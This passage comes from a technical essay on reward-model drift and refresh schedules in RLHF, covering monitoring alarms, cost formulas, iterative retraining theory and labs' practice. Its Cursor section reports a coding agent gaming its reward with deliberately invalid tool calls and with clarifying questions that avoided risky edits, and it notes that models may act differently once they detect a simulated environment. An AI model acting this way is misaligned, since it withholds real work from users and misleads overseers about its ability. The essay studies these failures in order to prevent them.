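Monitoring errors instead of inputs did not solve the problem. Dasari let ADWIN trigger retraining when it detected a change in the classifier's error rate. In 51 of 54 settings, ADWIN used its whole retraining budget on false alarms before the drift began. Dasari attributes this to fraud being so rare that the error rate becomes volatile. But ADWIN's bound on false alarms should also hold for rare errors if they are independent, so bursts of fraud may have contributed. A burst is a real change in the error rate, though it may end before a new model is ready. Dasari concludes that proof of such a change is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to show that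 retraining is worthwhile.

For a reward model, one can separate drift from harm with some arithmetic. Divide the comparisons it has to judge into topics. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the old and new shares of topic i, and let eᵢ and eᵢ′ be the reward model's old and new error rates on it. Then

change in overall error = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · eᵢ + Σ qᵢ · (eᵢ′ − eᵢ)

The first sum is the effect of a new mix of topics, which a lab can calculate from unlabelled prompts and its old audit results. The second is the effect of changes in accuracy within each topic, which the lab can measure only with fresh labels.

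Suppose half the prompts concern coding, 30% concern health and 20% are role-play:

| What changes | PSI of topic shares | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play rises to 40% and coding falls to 30%, with an error rate of 25% on every topic | 0.24 | 25% before and after |
| Topics shift in the same way, but error rates are 20% on coding, 25% on health and 40% on role-play | 0.24 | Rises from 25.5% to 29.5% |
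| Topics stay the same, but the error rate on role-play rises from 40% to 60% | 0 | Rises from 25.5% to 29.5% |

A PSI of 0.24 would set off Singh's alarm whether or not the reward model had become less accurate. The new errors on role-play would not set off any alarm.

Banks' usual thresholds don't take harm into account. Potgieter and colleagues trace them to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis, which treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a possible reason to rebuild the model, whatever the sample size. In their simulations with ten categories, a moderate shift with a true PSI of 0.1 crossed the upper threshold in 55% of samples of 50 cases but only 4% of samples of 200. The same shift would therefore lead a small bank to rebuild its model far more often than a large one.

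They propose that a bank first choose how much change it can tolerate, such as five percentage points in any category, and then test whether the change exceeds that. A lab could base its tolerance on how much harm a change would do. In the example above, where the error rates are 20%, 25% and 40%, a shift of up to five points in each topic's share changes overall error by at most one point if accuracy within each topic stays the same.

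### How Google Flu Trends went wrong

Google Flu Trends used search data to estimate the proportion of doctor visits in the United States that were for flu-like illness. It was meant to predict the reports of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which usually arrived about two weeks late. By February 2013, it was predicting more than double the proportion the CDC reported, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014). Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in late August 2011.

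Google chose the search terms for its flu model from 50 million candidates to fit only 1,152 data points, so some terms may have matched flu only because searches for them also peak in winter. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season, and Google updated the model that year.

Lazer and colleagues suspect that Google's changes to its search engine caused much of the later error. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting additional search terms. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" now returned possible diagnoses. Either change could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. The evidence is circumstantial because Google never documented the 45 search terms in its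 model.

If this explanation is right, Google itself caused the model's concept drift, in which the same number of searches came to correspond to less flu. An alarm on search volume would have helped little, because flu searches rise every winter. The CDC's reports, though late, could have revealed the problem, since the model's estimates were too high week after week. Even CDC data three weeks old predicted current flu better than Google's model did. The average error was 0.486 percentage points for Google Flu Trends, 0.311 for a forecast from past CDC data, and 0.232 for a forecast that combined them, so the search data were still useful when corrected with the CDC's reports.

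A lab could cause a similar error by adding buttons that suggest follow-up questions. Users might then ask more follow-ups even after good answers, and a monitor that treated these as a sign of dissatisfaction would show a false decline in satisfaction. The lab would know when it added the buttons, but that would help only if someone then compared the monitor with fresh labels. Google also knew when it changed its search engine, and that alone did not prevent the earlier error.

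### Why engineers ignore alerts

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers working in areas such as chatbots, self-driving cars and finance. False alarms were their most common complaint about handling data errors. Many teams set an alert on every input and output of a model, so at least one alert was likely to go off on most days. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and could recall only one in years critical enough to get people out of bed.

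Shankar and colleagues point out that too many false alarms also lower a system's overall accuracy. When a data check wrongly rejects an input, the system may fall back on an older or simpler model.

None of the engineers said their company had found the right alert settings. One said nobody knew how to choose the thresholds. Another had to wait at least two weeks for labels and called this delay the "number one problem", which monitoring tools did not address. Most worried less about slow, natural drift because they retrained often enough to keep up with it.

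Raising the thresholds also has a drawback. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers on the interviews, reports that experienced engineers preferred to see all the alerts and filter them themselves. Someone who knows a system's usual pattern of false alarms can learn something from a change in that pattern. But this knowledge is hard to pass on. One company had new engineers shadow a colleague on call until they knew the patterns, and when the person who had set a threshold left, others struggled to interpret it.

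Larger studies suggest that the problem is widespread. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, who also reported alert fatigue and difficulty setting thresholds. The survey did not measure how often alarms are right, and such measurements are rare. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 included no formal evaluation.

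### What an alarm can justify in RLHF

How much an alarm proves depends on how often it would sound anyway. Suppose harmful drift begins in one week out of 50, and a detector raises an alarm in 90% of those weeks and in 10% of all others. The chance that an alarm indicates harm is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%

In RLHF, monitors that track answers and reward scores raise alarms in nearly every successful run. If the chance of harm in any week is 2% and an alarm sounds every week, the chance of harm after an alarm is still 2%, so the alarm doesn't help the lab decide whether the reward model needs a refresh.

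Comparing the run with earlier healthy ones would make the alarm more informative. The lab can test whether answers have changed more than they usually do by the same step and at the same KL divergence, rather than whether they have changed since training began. This requires records of several runs that the lab has checked with labels and found healthy.

Input alarms are more useful for deciding which answers to label. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system, likewise treats drift indicators as "investigation signals" because a change in inputs does not prove that forecasts have got worse. For a reward model, investigating mainly means asking raters to judge the answers that have changed.

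Suppose a classifier trained to tell new answers from old ones finds a new style in 5% of the policy's answers. If the weekly audit assigns each pair the style of one chosen answer, a random sample of 480 pairs would include only about 24 with the new style. If the reward model were wrong on 30% of them, the standard error of that rate would be about nine percentage points, too large to tell whether the model did worse on the new style than elsewhere. Labelling 200 more such pairs would reduce this to about three points. The lab can then add these pairs to the audit at a reduced weight.

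The lab should base its decision to refresh on these labels, but not only on overall accuracy. If the reward model's error rate were 45% on the new style and 25% on everything else, the new style would raise the overall error rate by just one percentage point. For a bank, an increase this small might not justify a new model. But if the reward model overrates the new style, further training will make that style more common, so a lab may need to refresh the reward model while the overall increase is still small.

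### When labels take a year

Banks have a good reason to monitor inputs despite these problems. In du Pisanie and colleagues' example, a bank has to wait 12 months to see how many new borrowers default. If it checked only outcomes, it could lend for a year using a faulty scorecard (the model that estimates each borrower's risk). Comparing current applicants with those in the scorecard's training data gives the bank an earlier warning.

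In one example, a credit scorecard treats more than two enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit record for marketing purposes, every potential customer gains an enquiry and may look riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. A monitor could detect the extra enquiries long before any loan outcomes arrived. It could not determine whether the customers had changed, but an analyst could find the cause without waiting for defaults.

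A lab can usually get labels much sooner, but where specialists are scarce or outcomes take years, an input alarm may be the only evidence available. The lab can then reasonably pause training or delay a release. With the 16% chance of harm calculated above, a pause that would prevent the harm is worthwhile if the harm would be more than about six times as bad as the pause.

Even then, an input alarm doesn't give the lab the new preference labels it needs to refresh the reward model. The lab could reweight its old preference pairs instead, but the alarm doesn't show whether raters would still make the same choices.

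## Fixed, triggered and continuous refresh schedules

Many of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed dealt with slow drift by retraining often enough to keep up. A lab can do the same with its reward model if it can work out how often to retrain. Each refresh costs money for labels, computing and testing, but an outdated reward model does more damage the longer it stays in use. The simplest schedule balances the expense of refreshing against the damage from waiting.

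### A formula for the interval

Suppose each refresh costs C. The weekly harm from an outdated reward model starts at zero and rises by d with every week since the last refresh. A lab that refreshes every T weeks pays C/T a week for refreshes. The harm climbs from 0 to dT during each cycle, so it averages dT/2 a week. In total,

cost per week = C/T + dT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The sum is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + d/2, equals zero, which gives

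T = √(2C/d)

If C is $50,000 and the weekly harm grows by $4,000 each week, T is √25, or five weeks. The lab then pays $10,000 a week for refreshes and loses another $10,000 a week to harm.

A lab can only guess at d, but a bad guess has a limited effect on cost. If the lab overestimates d by a factor of four, it will refresh every two and a half weeks and pay $25,000 a week instead of $20,000. Refreshing every ten weeks would also cost $25,000 a week.

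Deployment delay adds to the cost without changing the best interval. If the lab needs L weeks to train and test a new version after collecting the labels, each version is already L weeks out of date on its first day:

cost per week = C/T + dT/2 + dL

The extra term doesn't contain T, so the answer is still five weeks. A two-week delay adds $8,000 a week. The lab can't recover this by refreshing more often, but each week it cuts from the delay saves $4,000 a week.

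This assumes that one refresh can start before the last one has finished. In one of Dasari's simulations, retrains were scheduled every 500 steps, but each took 520 steps and blocked the next. The system skipped every other one, so it ran only about 10 of the 20 budgeted retrains.

The formula also assumes that harm grows steadily, but overoptimisation could make it accelerate. If weekly harm grew with the square of the time since the last refresh, waiting twice as long as the best interval would raise the total cost by 67%, while refreshing twice as often would raise it by 42%. A lab unsure of the best interval should then choose a shorter one. The loss could also level off early, as it did for Meta's September reward model. If that is typical, cutting the interval from ten weeks to five would gain little, because the reward model would spend most of either interval at its lower level.

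### Fixed schedules against triggers

A trigger seems more efficient than a fixed schedule because it starts a refresh only when something has gone wrong. Dasari compared the two in 3,933 simulated runs. The main runs used streams of 10,000 cases in which the rule for the correct label began to change at case 5,000. The rule changed at once under abrupt drift, changed over 1,000 cases under gradual drift, and switched back and forth every 1,000 cases under recurring drift.

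Each policy could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times. The fixed schedule spaced its retrains evenly. The error trigger retrained when more than 27% of the last 200 predictions were wrong, and the third policy retrained when ADWIN detected a change in the error rate. The model stayed frozen between retrains, and the table gives its average accuracy after the drift began.

| Schedule | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
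|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| Error trigger | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| ADWIN trigger | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never retrain | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

The fixed schedule scored about 9 to 16 percentage points higher under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, the error trigger scored four points higher, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14 after correction for multiple tests). On real network-intrusion records with abrupt drift, the fixed schedule scored 0.884, the error trigger 0.780 and ADWIN 0.618, though Dasari had only three versions of that dataset.

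When retraining was fast, the error-triggered policy used its whole budget on false alarms before the drift began. The model's normal error rate was about 24%, and the average of 200 independent predictions has a standard error of about three points, so chance alone would often push the measured error past the 27% threshold. Slow retraining blocked most of the false alarms, and accuracy under abrupt drift rose from 0.493 to 0.717. A minimum gap between refreshes might have had the same effect.

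ADWIN had the opposite problem and used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift. It detects drift from a clear difference between older and newer errors, and a slow rise produces little difference.

These results probably exaggerate the weakness of triggers in one respect. In the simulation, a false alarm could leave a policy with no retrains left when the drift arrived, but a lab that wastes $50,000 on an unnecessary refresh can usually still pay for the next one. However, Dasari's triggers received every label immediately, and late labels would have slowed them. Dasari suggests adding triggered retrains to a fixed schedule, but did not test this.

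### Updating continuously

When Dasari let the model learn from every new case as it arrived, the choice of schedule no longer made a practical difference, because the model had already adapted by the time a retrain was due. On the main streams, average accuracy after the drift was between 0.771 and 0.774 for all four policies, including the one that never retrained. None of the 54 comparisons across three datasets showed a practically significant difference under criteria that Dasari had set in advance.

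The model was a linear classifier whose labels arrived immediately, whereas a reward model may have billions of parameters and raters may need days to label a batch. Asghari and colleagues' online RLHF is a closer test because it updates a reward model of about nine billion parameters after every 64 choices, but its simulated rater also answers immediately.

Asghari and colleagues explain why a lab can't keep shortening the interval in periodic RLHF. Each round restarts the reward model and the policy from their original weights and trains them on all the choices collected so far. Collecting 200,000 choices takes about eight rounds, so the lab processes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 batches' worth of data, though it collected only eight. Halving the interval would nearly double that work, while incremental updates avoid the repetition.

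They can also fail in their own way. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved the policy for a while and then made it much worse. Their update multiplies the change in the policy by

P(answer preferred to its rival) − ½ + ε

Without ε, training pushes the policy away from any answer that the reward model predicts will lose. Adding a small positive ε, which the researchers call an "affirmative nudge", prevented the collapse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to a version saved beforehand only delayed the collapse and gave a worse policy.

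### Pricing each refresh

*When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) treats retraining as a repeated choice between keeping the old model and paying to train a new one. Each choice affects later ones, and the operator has to make it before knowing how well either model will perform. Deploying a new model also carries its own risks. The paper's method revises its forecasts as new results come in, which a fixed schedule cannot do.

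Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a simple rule of this kind. After a drift alarm, it retrains only if

Δ · H ≥ ρ

where Δ is the accuracy lost, H is the number of cases expected before the next change, and ρ is the cost of retraining, measured in wrong predictions. Suppose a reward model has lost five percentage points of accuracy and will judge a million pairs before the next change. A refresh could prevent up to 50,000 errors, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than 50,000 errors would.

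That rule was a rival to the researchers' own, which has three possible responses:

- **Retrain** if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels, and accuracy has fallen by a set margin.
- **Alert** an engineer and keep watching if there is an alarm but either of the other conditions fails.
- **Roll back** if a newly trained model does worse than the old one in a two-stage trial, or if the incoming data look corrupted.

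Sadeghian and colleagues had expected this three-response rule to beat the simpler policies almost everywhere. They compared the policies on 13 data streams, counting each retrain as equivalent to a set number of wrong predictions. When that number was one or less, policies that retrained freely had the best average result on every stream. The three-response rule beat fixed-interval retraining, drift-triggered retraining and no retraining on four streams, but only when the number fell within a certain range. For one stream with abrupt drift, the range was 237 to 961. Retraining freely did better below that range, and not retraining did better above it.

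The simple cost rule also performed well. It beat the three-response rule on 10 of the 13 streams when each retraining counted as one error, and trailed it on five when each retraining counted as 100 errors.

The three-response rule did avoid many unnecessary retrains. On the same abrupt stream, it retrained 60 times before the drift across 30 runs, compared with 510 for the plain drift trigger. Rollback was meant mainly to undo the damage when a model learns from corrupted data, but on a stream with subtle corruption the rule did worse than both fixed-interval and drift-triggered retraining in all 30 runs.

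The rule was also limited by how quickly it could adapt. With the settings tested, waiting for labels, retraining and testing the new model took about 6,400 cases, so the rule could finish adapting only if changes were further apart than that. At the lowest prices, it beat the plain drift trigger on two of the three streams that met this condition. On the four streams with more frequent changes, it lost on three and roughly tied on the other.

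A lab can also pause the policy's training until raters have judged the suspicious answers, an option that none of these refresh schedules includes. Pausing lets the lab choose how far apart many of the changes come.

### A clock that counts policy movement

A reward model's accuracy won't change over several months if nobody trains the policy and the users and raters stay the same, but the model may become unreliable within days during a reinforcement learning run.

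Nie and colleagues' records suggest that elapsed time is a poor guide to when to refresh a reward model. Their September model lost 15 points after a 25-day gap between preference batches, the October model lost 16 after 31 days, and the November model lost only 11 after 41 days. The smallest loss followed the longest gap, though three intervals can't establish a rule.

A lab could instead measure how far the policy has moved since raters last compared its answers, using the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that wrote those answers. The best-known study of how far a policy can safely move is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Fitting such a curve takes far more labels than people could affordably supply, so a "gold-standard" reward model stood in for them. The researchers trained other reward models on its labels, optimised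 policies against those, and tracked the gold-standard score. For reinforcement learning they found

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

Here R is the change in the gold-standard score, and d is the policy's distance from its starting point, not the weekly harm in the schedule formula. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the data, so this β is not the strength of the KL penalty. The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, which reaches zero at

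d = exp(α/β − 1)

Beyond this distance, further training makes the answers worse. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20.

The curve also shows that stopping early sacrifices little of the gain. The policy has 85% of the maximum gain at half the peak distance (a KL divergence of 5), but only 61% at twice the peak distance (a KL divergence of 80). A lab that can't locate the peak precisely should therefore refresh the reward model well before it expects the policy to reach the peak.

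Later work has made the curve look less like a law. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that it also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but that a quadratic curve in d fits about as well. Two curves that fit the same points can put the peak in different places. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit rule for how the size of the preference dataset changes the curve. A lab therefore can't use the curve to calculate how much further the policy could safely move with twice as many labels.

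Overoptimisation can also begin at different points in runs that differ only in their random seed. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories. A reward model of similar strength scored the stories during training, and Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for the human expert. The point at which overoptimisation began varied considerably between seeds, even with the same data, so a fixed KL limit would be too low for some runs and too high for others.

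Ye and Benton tested two refresh schedules, both based on training steps rather than days. When the reward model followed a written scoring guide, they paused training every 50 steps and asked the expert to judge 100 new answers. If the expert's scores had fallen significantly, they rewrote the guide. They checked so often because they found overoptimisation difficult to reverse. But checking for it and choosing between candidate guides used most of their expert judgements.

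A reward model fine-tuned on an expert's full written feedback was refreshed at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps, and the exact interval made little difference within a reasonable range. A third reward model learned only the expert's numerical scores. Although it used as much data as the most heavily trained of the others, the policy began to overoptimise against it within 200 steps of every refresh. A safe interval therefore depends on the reward model as well as on how fast the policy changes. Most reward models in RLHF are closer to the third, since they learn from choices without explanations.

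The experiment covered two tasks with one or two runs per method, and used a language model in place of the expert. It did not compare triggered and fixed refreshes of the same reward model, so it can't show which is better.

Nie and colleagues measure movement differently, by how often the reward model prefers the new policy's answers to the old policy's. For successful versions of Meta's chat model, this figure was usually between 50% and 65%. For the twelfth version, it reached 70.7% on prompts from real users and fell to 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In a live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9% while its breadth hardly changed. The team now tries to keep the figure below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The next three versions stayed within this limit and engagement grew again, but the team had also changed its data and guidelines, so the limit may not fully explain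 the growth.

This limit is easy to apply because it needs no new labels. It also covers both rapid improvement and exploitation, since the reward model would score the new answers higher in either case. When a policy reaches the limit, the lab should ask raters to compare the answers before training further.

The lab can't schedule refreshes by policy movement alone, because users and raters change even while the policy stays still. It could refresh the reward model after a set amount of policy movement or a set number of weeks, whichever comes first. If the lab pauses training during the refresh, it loses training time, but the policy doesn't move while the new reward model is being prepared. The delay term dL in the earlier calculation then shrinks to the part caused by changes in users and raters.

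### How often labs refresh

The first published schedules were weekly. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes updating both the reward model and the policy about once a week. The *Llama 2* team trained five successive versions of its chat model on weekly batches of comparisons. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites Claude and the Llama models as evidence that repeated rounds work in real systems.

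Meta's chat team moved more slowly in late 2024, when its three gaps between batches ranged from 25 to 41 days. It released eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. Each release needed a seven-day test on live users, which alone would rule out daily releases.

Some systems are still updated weekly. *CoRe* (2026) describes a language model that rewrites queries for a video search engine. Every week, its developers train the current version for one pass over new search logs and release the result only if it passes several tests. The paper reports that the system had run this way for more than five months. The developers consider a week short enough because a model that rewrites text drifts more slowly than one that predicts clicks.

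The coding company Cursor has much shorter cycles. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, a model that suggests edits as a programmer types. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor releases a new version of Composer, its coding agent, as often as every five hours.

| System | What the developers update | Where the reward comes from | Interval |
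|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Reward model and policy | A model trained on human comparisons | About a week |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Preference data, then reward model and policy | Models trained on human comparisons | Weekly batches of data |
| Meta's chat characters, late 2024 | Reward model | A model trained on human comparisons | 25 to 41 days |
| *CoRe* | Policy | A set formula applied to search logs | A week |
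| Cursor Tab | Policy | Whether users accept a suggestion | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | Policy | Users' reactions to the agent's work | As little as five hours |

The systems with intervals measured in hours turn users' actions directly into rewards. Systems that need people to compare answers take a week or more. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, most other providers release a new model only every few months, although they may privately refresh their reward models more often.

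### Training on live users at Cursor

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor wanted it to make a suggestion only when the user had at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

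This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a policy that maximises the reward stays silent below that point.

The method needs frequent releases because the calculation behind each update is valid only for suggestions made by the current version of the policy. After an update, Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect their responses before it can update the policy again.

The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The new model mainly removed suggestions that users would have rejected.

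Composer works on longer tasks. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version for serious regressions and releases it if it passes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that training on data from older versions would make overoptimisation more likely. Meta has some evidence that fresh data matter even on a slower schedule: a policy trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations gained 10.6% more engagement depth than one trained on prompts from earlier versions.

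In live tests on Composer 1.5, code edits stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor does not give the number of users or the margin of error. These measures may also overlap with the reward. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano declined to describe the reward for Composer 2's main training run.

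Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways. The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

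The second exploit was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favoured stopping, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function.

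Both exploits arise for the same reason that Tab learns to stay silent: training favours an action that earns zero over an attempt with a negative expected reward. Cursor deliberately gave Tab this option and chose the point at which training would favour it, but created the same option twice by accident in Composer. A lab could look for such options before training by listing every action that ends an episode without a score.

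Cursor may not be able to keep its interval this short. Users now respond to most of Composer's edits within an hour, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect agents to work alone for several hours, which will delay feedback. Cassano says the company is still trying to shorten the interval while it finds stable settings, but will have to lengthen it as tasks grow.

Live training also has to start from a model that people already want to use, since a bad one would attract no feedback. Cassano's team therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulated environments first. In simulation, the team can also run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, while a live user provides only one attempt. He adds that the model can sometimes detect that an environment is simulated and behaves differently in it, a problem that training on real sessions avoids.

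A lab that relies on a learned reward model can't simply copy the five-hour cycle. Cursor updates the policy every few hours from users' reactions, but its engineers patch the rules that turn those reactions into rewards by hand. The policy can change within a day if programmers begin to want shorter edits, but when a rule is wrong, each new version learns from the same mistake until somebody notices it. Cursor does not report how long either exploit lasted.

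## Whether retraining repairs a reward model's errors or reinforces them

When Cursor found a mistake in its reward, its engineers corrected the reward rule by hand. A lab with a learned reward model has to correct it with new training data, but the answers in that data come from a policy that has already adapted to the mistake. If the policy now overuses a bad kind of answer, raters can mark it down and the next reward model will improve. If the policy has instead stopped writing a good kind of answer because the reward model scored it too low, raters will never see that kind of answer, and the new data won't correct the error.

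### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse models that change the data they later learn from. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once it is in use. Each round of retraining then picks

θ_(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_t)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model, because it already fits that data as well as possible.

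Retraining reaches a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Let ε be the farthest the data can move when the parameters move by one unit, L the fastest the slope of the loss can change, and γ a measure of how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εL/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to at most about a thousandth of its initial value. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

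A stable point can also be worse than another model available to the operator. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The chance of heads is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx, where x is 1 or −1, and the model predicts 0.5 + θx. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25. When x is 1, the model predicts heads with 75% probability, which is exactly right, and its average squared error is 0.188. With θ = ⅓, it would predict 83% when the true chance was 77%, yet its error would be only 0.183, because the more extreme prediction makes the coin more predictable. Retraining misses this model because each round fits the current data without accounting for how new predictions will change the coin's bias.

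A reward model can accurately predict raters' choices on new comparisons and still lead the policy to give worse answers. Suppose raters like a policy to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, but the reward model underrates such questions. The policy stops asking them, so the next batch of comparisons contains none. The reward model predicts raters' choices on that batch well, so retraining barely changes it, and the policy still doesn't ask clarifying questions.

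Wolf and colleagues point out that this theory covers repeated RLHF, since each reward model leads to a policy and each policy to a new set of answers. They also explain that the theory doesn't guarantee RLHF will settle, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy. Their own KL penalty was so weak (0.0001) that, at the optimum, an extra 0.001 points of reward would multiply an answer's odds by about 22,000. The effect is smaller in real training, but it can still be much stronger than the theorem allows.

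More recent theory is more optimistic about strong feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, supposes that the average outcome is a·s + b·f, where f is the model's current prediction and s is a signal that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. With a penalty δ on large predictions, retraining gives

f_(t+1) = (a·s + b·f_t) / (1 + δ)

This converges to a multiple of s whenever b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Even if ranking determines 90% of the clicks on an item and quality only 10%, retraining eventually follows quality, but slowly. Without a penalty, it takes about 22 rounds to remove 90% of the original error.

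Raters' preferences could be the stable signal for a reward model. But Hardt assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, which fails if the policy has stopped asking questions. Hardt also assumes that the model is flexible enough to fit the target, which fails if the reward model is too small. Raters can also be wrong, and retraining will then converge on their mistake.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

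Wolf and colleagues repeated RLHF four times with a policy of 410 million parameters. A reward model with seven billion parameters served as the rater, supplying preferences on 1,000 prompts per round. Smaller reward models, with 70 or 160 million parameters, learned from those preferences. The team then used the large model to measure each policy's true reward. They ran nearly all configurations with eight random seeds.

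The researchers compared three training sets for the reward model: the newest comparisons, an equally large sample from all rounds, and everything collected so far. Using all the data worked best, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. All three improved on a single round of RLHF. In the first round, the true reward became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, while in the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences.

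By the fourth round, keeping the labels from every round gave the reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. The sample from all rounds was no larger than the newest batch and did only slightly better than that batch alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more labels, not from any special value in the old ones. Keeping old labels still enlarges the training set cheaply, because the lab has already paid for them, although each refresh takes more compute as the rounds accumulate.

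Gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The small reward model's average scores moved closer to the simulated rater's, but the two sets of scores still diverged when the policy moved far from its starting point. Wolf and colleagues put both sets on the same scale and measured the difference between their distributions with maximum mean discrepancy. This measure can miss serious disagreement because two reward models can produce the same distribution of scores while ranking answers in opposite orders.

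The team also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. For models with 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or their weights brought little improvement over the newest reward model. For models with 160 million, averaging the scores or using the lowest score came close, by the fourth round, to the result of keeping all the data. Both methods require running every old reward model on every new answer.

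The starting point for each round's policy also made a large difference. Restarting from the supervised checkpoint, the model from before any reinforcement learning, was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had made their answers less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to choose from. Starting partway between the old starting point and the latest policy improved results on average but did not fix the runs that had overoptimised badly.

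The drawback of restarting is that the policy has to relearn everything earlier rounds taught it. Wolf and colleagues suspect that the halfway start might catch up with restarting after more rounds, especially with larger reward models, but they ran only four.

### Alignment collapse

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, are less confident that retraining repairs errors. They ask what a policy would maximise if its training took into account that its answers will become the reward model's next training data. The result is an effective reward with two parts:

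effective reward = r(q, a) + g · I(q, a)

r(q, a) is the usual score. I(q, a) describes how the reward model's parameters would change if answer a had slightly more weight in its training data, and g is the direction of parameter change that would most increase the policy's average score. The product of I(q, a) and g, called the parameter-steering term, is positive if writing the answer would raise the policy's future scores and negative if it would lower them.

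Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves this term out. The policy moves towards answers that the current reward model overrates, and raters then judge those answers. By the time the reward model has learned to score them correctly, the policy has moved on to other overrated answers. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure to reach good behaviour "alignment collapse".

They propose adding the missing term to the reward. The exact version takes too much computation for a large model, so they use a simpler one that considers only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. For a reward model that learns from numerical ratings, it is

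correction = −(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

where U is the answer's true value and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly training on the answer changes its score. Suppose one answer scores 5 but deserves 2, while another scores 4 and deserves 4. If ‖∇r‖² is 1 and the correction has a weight of 0.5, the overrated answer drops to 3.5 and the honest one wins.

Because a lab doesn't know U, the practical version uses the change in an answer's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If the latest update lowered the score, the method treats the new score as still too high.

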